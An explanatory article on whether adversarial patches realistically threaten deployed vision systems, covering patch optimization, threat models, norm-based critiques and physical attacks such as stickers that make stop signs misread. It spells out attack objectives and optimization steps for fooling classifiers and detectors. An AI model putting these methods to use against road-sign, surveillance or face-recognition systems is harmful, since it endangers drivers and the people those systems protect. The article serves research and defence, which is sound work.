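# Whether adversarial patches are a realistic threat to deployed vision systems

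## What a patch attack is and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes an image-recognition model give a wrong answer when the pattern appears in the camera's view. It covers only part of the scene and is usually a printed sticker, a poster or a piece of clothing. It need not look like anything in particular, because a computer program chooses its colours, adjusting them over many rounds until the model makes a mistake.

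The best-known example is from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), in which Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Researchers had by then spent several years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. Most of that work concerned small-norm perturbations, which change nearly every pixel of an image too slightly for people to notice. A patch is noticeable, but an attacker can print it, carry it and put it in front of a camera they can't otherwise access.

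Cameras use models of this kind to read road signs, check faces and monitor buildings, so the sticker raised the worry that someone could fool these systems. Researchers still disagree about whether that worry is realistic. Some think the visible patch is the attack that a person standing in front of a camera could actually carry out, while others think that person would find something easier to do. In any particular system, much depends on what the attacker knows about the model, how the camera changes the pattern, and what the rest of the product does with a wrong answer.

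### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values, which engineers commonly scale to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). The network multiplies and adds these values, layer after layer, using weights fixed during training, and produces one raw score for each class it can name. The softmax function converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as probabilities, as most of the field does. The 97% for "banana" is one of these softmax outputs.

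The classes compete because the numbers add up to 1, and the classifier must output one label even when a photograph shows several things. Brown and colleagues think their patch exploits this. They suggest that training on single labels teaches a network to detect the most salient item in the frame, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. When they pasted in a picture of a real toaster as a control, it fooled the classifiers far less often than the patch did, which is consistent with their conjecture.

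An object detector also has to locate things. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the first of a long family of detectors. The original version resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, the network predicts one set of class probabilities and two boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. That makes 98 boxes per picture, most of which contain no object. A box's score for "person" is its confidence multiplied by the probability of "person" in its cell.

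The software then discards every box whose score falls below a fixed threshold. Several of the boxes left may surround the same object, so it next runs non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the other boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes (*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, 2023).

The clean-up determines what an attacker has to achieve. A hiding attack makes a system miss an object that is present, so it must push every candidate box around the object below the threshold. If it suppresses only the strongest box, the clean-up keeps the next strongest and the system still reports the object. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, rates detectors as harder targets than classifiers, largely for this reason. An appearing attack makes a system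 report an object that is absent, which takes only one box above the threshold. Brown and colleagues expected their sticker to make a detector report a toaster while leaving the banana's box intact, but they did not test this.

In a deployed vision system, the model is one component among several. Light passes through a lens to a sensor, a processor in the camera adjusts the image, and other software crops or resizes it before it reaches the network. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides traffic-sign recognition into image acquisition, preprocessing, detection and classification. According to the same paper, sign recognition relies mainly on cameras, whereas obstacle detection can combine several kinds of sensor.

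A vision system that processes video may use tracking-by-detection, in which a separate program links the detections in one frame to those in the next and keeps a record of each object. The tracker can follow an object through a frame in which the detector missed it, but it can also prolong a mistake. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) surveys an attack called Tracker Hijacking, which disturbs a few scattered frames and causes a long-lasting tracking failure.

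Something then has to act on the model's output. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of research on attacks against vehicle perception, places two modules after perception in a self-driving car. Planning predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. A door lock may have a simpler rule, such as opening when a face matches a stored one closely enough. The last step may also be a person, such as a guard who compares the match with the visitor or an operator who checks alarms. Model-level success is the share of images or frames in which the model's output is wrong. System-level success means that the whole product does the wrong thing. The toaster attack succeeded only at the model level, because nothing acted on the label.

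### How an optimizer finds a patch

Before 2017 the usual recipe for a targeted adversarial example began with one particular image. The attacker looked for a nearby image that raised the probability of the chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value within some small distance ε of the original. The recipe yields well-hidden changes, but only for that image. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one pattern that works across many images, positions and viewing conditions, so they replaced the single image with an average:

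$$J(p) = \underset{x,\,l,\,t}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right], \qquad \hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\; J(p)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $p$ is the patch, a small grid of colour values. Nothing else changes during the search.
- $x$ is a photograph that the program draws at random from a training set $X$.
- $l$ is a location in the photograph, drawn from a distribution $L$.
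- $t$ is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn from a distribution $T$.
- $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the photograph with the patch in it. The operator $A$ applies $t$ to the patch and overwrites the pixels at $l$ with the result.
- $\hat{y}$ is the target class ("toaster"), and $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the classifier's softmax output for it.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random draws of $x$, $l$ and $t$. It gives each patch a score, $J(p)$, and $\arg\max$ picks out the patch $\hat{p}$ with the highest score.

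One step of the search goes like this. The program draws a batch of, say, 40 photographs, and for each one a location and a transformation. It pastes the current patch into all 40 and runs them through the classifier, noting the log-probability of "toaster" each time. It then works backwards through the network and through the pasting operation to compute a gradient: for every colour value in the patch, how much the log-probability would rise if that value rose a little. It averages the 40 gradients, moves the patch a short distance in the direction they indicate, and clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. With $\eta$ for the length of the step and $m$ for the size of the batch,

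$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(p + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_p \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x_i, l_i, t_i))\right)$$

The next step uses new photographs, locations and transformations. Because the background keeps changing, a pattern that suits only one photograph helps little, and over many steps the patch comes to work on most photographs.

The logarithm heavily penalizes total failures, which pushes the search towards patches that work on nearly all photographs, even if they give "toaster" a lower probability. Suppose that one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 on half of the photographs and 0.001 on the other half, while another gives it 0.4 on all of them. The first has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.4), but the second has the higher average log-probability (about −0.9 against −3.5), so it scores higher on the objective.

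The averaging over $t$ comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which named the method expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a slight change of angle or lighting, so Athalye and colleagues included such changes in the optimization and sought images that worked on average across them. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and tested each one under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, lighting and noise. On average, the classifier returned the chosen class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. It also labelled a baseball as an espresso, the class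 the baseball's pattern was optimized for, in 59 out of 100 photographs.

Athalye and colleagues still wanted their objects to look normal, and their objective included a penalty for visible difference. Brown and colleagues dropped the penalty. (They tried a disguised version too, which they held close to a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effect.)

An attack of this kind is optimized only for the conditions in $T$. Nobody can list every effect of the lens, the printer and the weather, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that they optimize over an approximation. They also found that a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the object. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) varied the range of rotations used to train a patch and described the result as "jack-of-all-trades, master of none". The size of the patch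 in the image had the most influence on whether it worked. A "universal" patch is therefore universal only over the distributions the attacker sampled, and at a size the attacker can manage to show the camera.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers who study small-norm perturbations generally measure their size in one of three ways, which Carlini and Wagner define for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one.

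- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. A pixel counts if any of its three colour values has changed.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in every value, add the squares up and take the root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change in any single value, however many values change.

Image files usually store colour in steps from 0 to 255, and robustness tests commonly limit changes to 8 of these steps, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who shifts all 150,528 values by that much produces an $L_2$ distance of $8/255 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 12.2. Another attacker changes only a square of 50 by 50 pixels but can fill it freely. If each of the square's 7,500 values changes from one extreme to the other, the $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{7{,}500}$, or about 87.

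| Measure | 8/255 on every value | Patch of 50 × 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels changed) | 50,176, or 100% | 2,500, or about 5% |
| $L_2$ | about 12.2 | up to about 87 |
| $L_\infty$ | about 0.031 | up to 1 |

The figure of 87 is a maximum. On a mid-grey background no value can move by more than half the scale, so the maximum falls to about 43, still more than three times the size of the faint change. An attacker limited to an $L_2$ change of 12.2 could flip a square of at most 7 by 7 pixels from black to white.

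Which of the two changes is larger therefore depends on the measure. The patch is smaller by $L_0$ but much larger by $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Showing that no change within an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 can alter a model's answer guarantees nothing about patches. *Security Matters* (2018) explains that $L_2$ accumulates over the values in an image, so the same faint change measures about 24 on an image with twice the width and height, while $L_\infty$ stays at 0.031. An $L_2$ figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the image.

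### The parts of a threat model

Choosing a measure and a limit defines what the attacker may do. Security researchers want such definitions to be explicit and complete, and call them threat models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as the parts of a threat model. Without these, they argue, nobody can falsify the claim that a defence works, because its designer can always reply that a successful attack did not count. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add the order in which attacker and defender move.

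A threat model specifies, among other things, the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Against a detector, the corresponding goals are to hide an object that is there (a hiding attack) or to make the detector report one that isn't (an appearing attack). In face recognition, the attacker usually wants either to evade identification or to impersonate a particular person. Researchers should choose a measure of success that fits the goal, but that measure may not reveal much about harm. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, assumes an untargeted attacker who tampers with either the camera input or the radar input, never both, to degrade perception in general. Average accuracy suits that goal, but it would not show whether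 the car missed a pedestrian in its path.

The action space is everything the attacker may do. For a patch, it might be "fill a region of up to 5% of the frame with any colours, without choosing where it lands". Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into classes by what a human observer would tolerate. The action space also specifies when the attacker may interfere, which you cannot tell from looking at the sticker. Drenkow and colleagues trained a detector so that a printed bull's-eye next to a person made it report a teddy bear. This closely resembles a patch attack in use, but it required tampering with the model's training, which somebody with only a finished product and a printer cannot do. Researchers call this a backdoor, whereas an adversarial patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

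Whichever side moves first, attacker or defender, has to anticipate the other. If the attacker goes first with a fixed pattern, the defender can collect examples and train the next model on them, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as a significant advantage. If the defender goes first and cannot change the model afterwards, the model has to withstand every pattern that anyone might later find. Research on defences has mostly assumed this second case. Printed patches fall somewhere between the two, because a poster is hard to revise once it is on the wall, but its maker can optimize another against the updated model.

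### What the attacker knows

The white-box attack is one extreme, in which the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights. The optimization step above needs this access because it works backwards through the network. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume white-box attackers, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. They add that a defence that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand less informed ones, while the reverse does not hold. This is a sound rule for designing defences, but it does not imply that real attackers have the weights, and white-box success rates are easy to misread as estimates of what an outsider could do.

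A black-box attack does not use the target model's internals. One way to attempt it is to optimize the patch against a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker can inspect, and hope that the patch also works on the target. A patch that does is said to transfer. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. All five were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so the surrogates were closely related to the target. The model inside a commercial product may differ more from the surrogates, and how much this lowers the patch's success rate is an empirical question.

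An attacker may instead be able to query the target. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the system returns its confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the final label. Scores are more useful because the attacker can see from small rises and falls whether a change helped. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is easy with an online service but tedious for someone who has to hold printouts up to a camera. The attacker can also use the target's answers to train a surrogate, then attack the surrogate with full access.

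An attacker may also have neither and print a pattern that somebody else has published. Brown and colleagues warned that people could share patches over the internet, and they claimed that an attacker need not know the type of classifier. Their evidence for that claim is thin. When they tried a patch on a phone app it was not designed for, it transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

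Sources define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently, so it is worth checking what a given paper means. NIST counts query attacks as black-box and uses "gray-box" only for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies query attacks as gray-box and keeps "black-box" for attacks that rely only on transfer.

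### Changing the pixels or changing the scene

Threat models often leave another assumption unstated, that the attacker can set the input values directly, pixel by pixel. Carlini and colleagues observe that this assumption is common in research on adversarial examples. It holds for some products, such as a site with an automatic content filter, where the attacker uploads the image file. But someone trying to fool a car or a security camera can't set the pixel values unless they have already broken into its electronics.

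*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital from physical attacks by when the change is made. Digital attacks alter the pixels after the camera has formed the image. Physical attacks alter the object or the path of the light (with a transparent film over the lens, for example) before the image is formed, so the attacker cannot directly set the pixel values that reach the network. The printer shifts the colours, and distance, angle, lighting, the lens and the camera's processing change the pattern further. Faint changes spread over a whole picture suffer most because the camera may not record them clearly, which is a large part of why physical attacks tend to use bold patterns.

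Many patch experiments fall between the two. To get the success rates in their comparison, Brown and colleagues used software to paste each patch at random positions in 400 test photographs, with the optimizer's colours unchanged and no camera involved. They also printed the patch, but reported that trial as photographs and a video, without a success rate.

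## The argument that small, invisible perturbations describe no real attacker

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against adversarial examples, and most of them limited the attacker to small-norm perturbations. Many of the researchers claimed that their work would make deployed systems more secure. Gilmer and colleagues doubted this because they could not identify a real attacker who would accept such a limit. They agreed that small-norm perturbations fool neural networks surprisingly easily, but rejected the inference that a model which withstands them is safer in use.

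Their own definition of an adversarial example sets no limit on size, and the input need not resemble one that the model handled correctly.

### Five classes of attacker action

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they choose their own starting input and by what a person looking at the result would have to believe about it. This gives five classes:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input at random and may change it only so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original. They found no convincing scenario for this class.
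- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives the input, but may change it visibly as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone who wants to get a compromising photograph of a particular person past a website's filter can alter it a good deal, provided that the person stays recognizable. People who stream paid boxing matches illegally are in a similar position.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may produce anything that would look ordinary to a person. Suppose that a building's cameras search for the faces of a banned group, while guards who don't know those faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group can try any disguise that leaves a plausible, mostly uncovered face.
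- Content-constrained input: the attacker may produce anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any email that still advertises the product.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may produce anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold whatever he likes up to its face-recognition camera.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing example. They agreed that being hard to notice often helps, because the attacker can deny the attack more easily and may be able to repeat it for longer. But someone whose invisible change fails can make a larger one or start from a different input. Perhaps the most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could use stickers or scratches of any size,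 or knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a convincing scenario might still turn up, but thought that even then researchers should study the other classes of attack too.

### What the standard rules leave out

Nearly every defence paper they surveyed used the same rules. The attacker receives an image $x$, drawn at random from the data, along with its correct label $y$. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$, and looks for the one that does the most damage:

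$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen measure, such as $L_2$ or $L_\infty$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Researchers then report how often the model errs on average:

$$\underset{(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x + \delta_{adv}) \neq y\right)\right]$$

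The function $f$ gives the model's answer, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when that answer is wrong and 0 when it is right.

Real attackers are seldom given a random input to start from. Someone writing a computer virus, for example, has no reason to begin with somebody else's virus and change as little of it as possible. Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. If a model errs on 5% of ordinary images, this takes about 20 attempts on average. Many of the defences they reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary images, and so easier to beat this way than models with no defence.

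The score is also an average over images, so it guarantees nothing about the worst case. If a defended model still classifies 70% of the test images correctly under attack, an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of the other 30%. More than 30% may be vulnerable, because the search for $\delta_{adv}$ can miss the most damaging perturbation. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had by then shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers reported. Computing the score exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

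Norms also track human perception badly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel, which people barely notice but which is a large change by any of the usual norms. Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels shows a white square of 50 by 50 pixels on a black background, and the square moves one pixel to the right. One column of 50 pixels turns from white to black and another turns from black to white, so 300 colour values change by the full range. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 1. A faint change of 8/255 to every value gives distances of only 12.2 and 0.031. A test that permits changes of up to 8/255 therefore excludes the shift, although hardly anyone would see it. In a photograph with texture everywhere, nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value, and the $L_2$ distance grows further.

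Raising $\epsilon$ enough to allow the shift does not solve this, because images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, and a norm measures neither.

Gilmer and colleagues then ran a small experiment on a defence that Madry and colleagues had built for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The defence was meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and nobody had broken it under those standard rules. The new attack left the digit alone and changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from any bright stroke. The defended model failed on every image. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the picture and required no knowledge of the model, caused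 an error within six attempts half of the time. Gilmer and colleagues compare the background attack to the adversarial patch, which also leaves the object alone. Their definition of "background" works only for digits this simple, so the experiment is better evidence about this one defence than about photographs.

Later writers have made the same complaint. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) calls the assumption of bounded perturbations "restrictive and misleading". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the set of images within a given norm as a threat model and warns against treating it as a complete theory of perceptual similarity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts norms as a natural starting point but criticizes threat models that treat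 every direction of change alike and apply one limit to every image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models against visible natural variation, such as changes in lighting and weather, which a deployed camera will meet even without an attacker.

### Why researchers study small changes anyway

Seven months after the critique appeared, Carlini and colleagues conceded most of it. They called the small-norm threat model "highly limited" and said that it does not perfectly match real threats. (Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers.) They still considered it useful because its rules are exact and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

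The first of these reasons is hard to dismiss. A person can judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but nobody has a formula for that judgement. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that if a second neural network does the judging, an attacker may fool both networks at once. Gilmer and colleagues met the same obstacle when calling for better measures. As a stopgap, they suggested training a model on some kinds of harmless change and testing it on others.

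Research on language models suggests what happens without exact rules. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare small-norm research with work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Researchers have not agreed on limits for what a jailbreak may look like, and they often use another language model to decide whether the output is harmful, so it is difficult to compare two defences or tell whether the field has improved. *Position* describes small-norm robustness as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and recommends that researchers define similar problems for language models. It also asks researchers to state whether a paper studies a real security weakness or tries to advance scientific understanding, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for.

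The second reason is, in effect, that small-norm robustness is necessary for security but not sufficient. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defences, makes the same claim, as do Rando and colleagues. The claim holds for an attacker who can alter any pixel as long as the image's content is preserved, because faint changes are among that attacker's options. It does not hold for an attacker with a sticker. A patch that covers 5% of the picture leaves the other 95% alone, so the person who prints it cannot make a faint change to every pixel. A model could in principle be vulnerable to either attack without being vulnerable to the other, so resistance to small-norm perturbations is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to patches.

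Mangal and colleagues report a similar objection, that the threat model is too weak because real attackers do not respect the limit on perturbation size, and too strong because it gives the attacker complete control over the model's input. They reply that the work has been useful elsewhere. Researchers have adapted small-norm methods to rotations, for example by limiting the angle instead of the pixel changes, and some studies found that training against small-norm perturbations also improved resistance to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues were less hopeful in 2018. They argued that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced the small-norm test as a toy problem in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems, but that the best solutions optimized the test directly and seemed not to carry over. The two accounts are compatible, since a benefit can extend to some kinds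 of change and not to others, but neither establishes a benefit against patches.

The dispute matters in practice for certified defences, which prove that no perturbation within a certain distance of a given image can change the model's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on certification, point out that the proof covers whatever answer the model gave, even a wrong one. An attacker may already have altered the image, so the certificate can apply to the attacker's answer. In their extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class for every input would always be certified, though it would be useless. The guarantee also usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the image. The researchers worry that a company that trusts the word "certified" will skip other protections, and they say that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual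 security". Mangal and colleagues, who think research on certified defences is worthwhile, acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted them and that companies deploy vulnerable models regardless.

Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small perturbations for reasons other than security. An image that differs only slightly from a labelled one should have the same label, so researchers can test a model on many new images without labelling them. Carlini and colleagues add that a deliberate search for errors finds rare failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. They also treat the gap between human and model performance on these images as a measure of how differently the two recognize things.

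Goodfellow recorded two disagreements in the 2018 paper. He thought that basic research on small perturbations might have implications for security later. He also objected to the emphasis on ordinary test error, because what matters in security is whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it. He thought the choice between an accurate model and a robust one should depend on how often an attacker is likely to be present. In his graph comparing an undefended classifier with two defended ones, the first defended model was the best choice only if small-norm attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the second was never the best choice. The graph quantifies the critics' complaint, since anyone who adopts such a defence needs to believe that small-norm attackers exist and turn up fairly often.

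Attackers who rely on imperceptible changes are most plausible where they supply the pixels themselves. *AdVersarial* (2018) replies directly to Gilmer and colleagues, calling perceptual ad-blocking a "perfect example" of a case where restricting attackers to such changes is appropriate. These ad-blockers use a classifier to recognize advertisements by their appearance, in some cases from a screenshot of the whole web page. Publishers and advertising networks control much of what appears in that screenshot, so their changes reach the classifier without passing through a printer or camera. They have money at stake, and presumably want human readers to see the page exactly as designed. The study attacked eight ad classifiers, seven for images and one for sound.

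This is the best counterexample, though a critic could still argue that an advertiser would accept a visible change to the page if an invisible one failed. It also has little bearing on road signs and security cameras.

### Invisible changes in front of a camera

Small-norm perturbations had seemed even less useful to physical attackers, because printing and photographing an image tends to destroy them. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), most of them at Intel, set out to show that this protection is unreliable. They thought security practitioners had dismissed the threat too quickly, and they quote feedback from the organizers of the Black Hat security conference that "industry hasn't cared much because it doesn't impact most of them".

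The difficulty for the attacker lies in the gradient, because the optimizer has to work backwards through the printer and the camera, and nobody has an exact formula for what they do to an image. Earlier attackers simulated these distortions, or allowed themselves larger changes. Xu and colleagues used a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. If $d$ stands for everything that the printer, the camera and the cropping do to an image, then

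$$f(d(x+\delta)) = f(x + \delta + C), \qquad C = d(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)$$

$C$ is the difference between the photograph and the original file. The program calculates the model's error from the real photograph, but treats $C$ as a constant when it calculates the gradient, as though the printer and camera had added a fixed amount to each pixel. This approximation is crude, but it works because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel, and a pixel that is brighter in the file generally comes out brighter in the photograph.

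In the first test, they printed six ImageNet images on an office laser printer, photographed the sheet with a handheld iPhone 13 Pro, and cropped out the images for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. After each photograph, the program changed the pixel values by 1/255, within the limit, and they printed the sheet again. They did this for 12 rounds. Before any attack, the classifier recognized five of the six images. The table shows how many it still recognized in the photographs afterwards.

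| Limit on each pixel value | Ordinary attack | Attack with the straight-through estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With only six images, each one counts for almost 17 percentage points. All the results came from one printer, one phone and one classifier, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The sheets carried markers that let the software straighten and crop each picture precisely. The attacker also needs the model's weights and, at every step, a photograph from the camera pipeline. Xu and colleagues support the word "imperceptible" with the small limits and pictures of the results, but did not test it on human viewers. Gilmer and colleagues' point about norms applies here too, although the claim is believable at 4/255.

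The second test, of patches, took place entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. Xu and colleagues placed a picture of city art on rectangular screens in 20 simulated scenes and altered it within various limits to attack a detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians. They scored the detector by AP50, a measure from 0% to 100% of how well it finds objects, which accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The detector scored 43.29% with the unaltered picture, 33.20% with a limit of 2/255, 17.12% with 4/255 and 4.22% with 8/255. At 8/255 it missed 436 objects, up from 306 with the unaltered picture, and reported 110 that did not exist, up from 15. With no limit on the change, the score was 0%.

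Nobody printed these patches or put them in front of a real camera. Xu and colleagues also left making the perturbations withstand changes in the surroundings to future work. They advise practitioners to assume that physical attacks can be as effective as digital ones, which goes well beyond what six printed images and a simulator can show. In their print test, they reported a large gap between the physical attack and the same attack on the digital files.

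A patch optimized without the estimator and without any limit on the change lowered the score only to 38.73%, doing less damage than the patch restricted to 2/255. Having the simulator's real output during optimization mattered more than having strong colours, which weakens the assumption that a physical attack has to be conspicuous.

It does not identify the attacker whom Gilmer and colleagues could not find, one who has to use small, invisible perturbations. The most plausible candidate wants an altered picture to stay beside a road for weeks without anyone removing it, and would benefit from a change that passers-by cannot see. But the unlimited patch did the most damage in the simulator, and an attacker who failed with the faint version could use it instead.

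## The argument that visible patches match what physical attackers can do

Someone who wants to fool a car's camera usually can't get into its electronics, but can reach the objects in its view. The argument for patches starts from this difference in access. *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on object detectors, objected that most earlier attacks changed every pixel slightly, which is hardly feasible against webcams and self-driving cars. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, argued that an attacker with no control over a vehicle's systems may still be able to alter the objects it relies on. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) goes further and claims that attacks which add small changes to pixels cannot work in the physical world. Xu and colleagues'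 printed images show that this is too strong, though their attacker needed a fresh photograph from the target's camera at every step, whereas someone making a patch can do all the computing beforehand.

A patch can also be reused, because its pattern doesn't depend on a particular scene. Brown and colleagues imagined attackers printing a pattern that someone else had made. In *REAP*, a 2022 study of patches on road signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues considered one sticker design per type of sign more realistic and more alarming than a design for a single photograph, because an attacker could distribute a few designs for use on millions of signs.

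One objection to visible patches is that people can notice them. Brown and colleagues replied that many models run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, likewise treats visibility as a minor drawback where human oversight is minimal, and adds that attackers can disguise patches as logos, signs or graffiti. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who carries the patch past a surveillance camera, on the grounds that papers, phones and posters blend into everyday surroundings. These are plausible assumptions about how people behave, but they need their own evidence.

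### From a toaster sticker to a stop sign

Brown and colleagues claimed that their attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle, the type of classifier or the other items in the scene. Their digital tests support the claim about other items, because the patch worked at random positions in photographs of unrelated things. The price was size: a universal patch had to be far larger than a change designed for one image. (Another group had fooled a classifier on most of a set of tiny pictures by altering a single pixel in each.)

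The support for the other claims is weaker. The optimizer rotated the patch at random, but the printable version comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The optimizer never varied the light, so the claim about lighting rests on the printed sticker, for which Brown and colleagues gave no success rate. The claim about the type of classifier was already in doubt because the sticker did poorly on the phone app. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because they had not restricted the sticker to colours that a printer reproduces well.

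Eykholt and colleagues did their work at about the same time and put much more effort into the physical side. They wanted stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign from many distances and angles. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the change $\delta$ to the sign's colours that minimizes

$$\lambda\, \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \underset{x_i \sim X^V}{\mathbb{E}}\; J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

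- $M$ is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the change on the sign, since the attacker cannot alter whatever is behind it. Eykholt and colleagues also gave the mask the shape of graffiti.
- $\|M \cdot \delta\|_p$ is the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the optimizer penalizes it.
- $\mathrm{NPS}$ is a non-printability score, taken from earlier work on adversarial eyeglasses. For each colour in the stickers, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce. A printable colour has a distance of zero from one of them, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.
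- $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, drawn from a collection $X^V$. Some are photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and software produced the other variations by cropping, brightening or distorting.
- $T_i$ shifts and tilts the stickers to match the sign in picture $i$.
- $J$ is a loss that shrinks as the classifier $f$ moves towards the attacker's chosen answer, $y^*$.

Athalye and colleagues had only simulated the changes in viewing conditions, but Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs because they thought a simulation could miss subtle physical effects.

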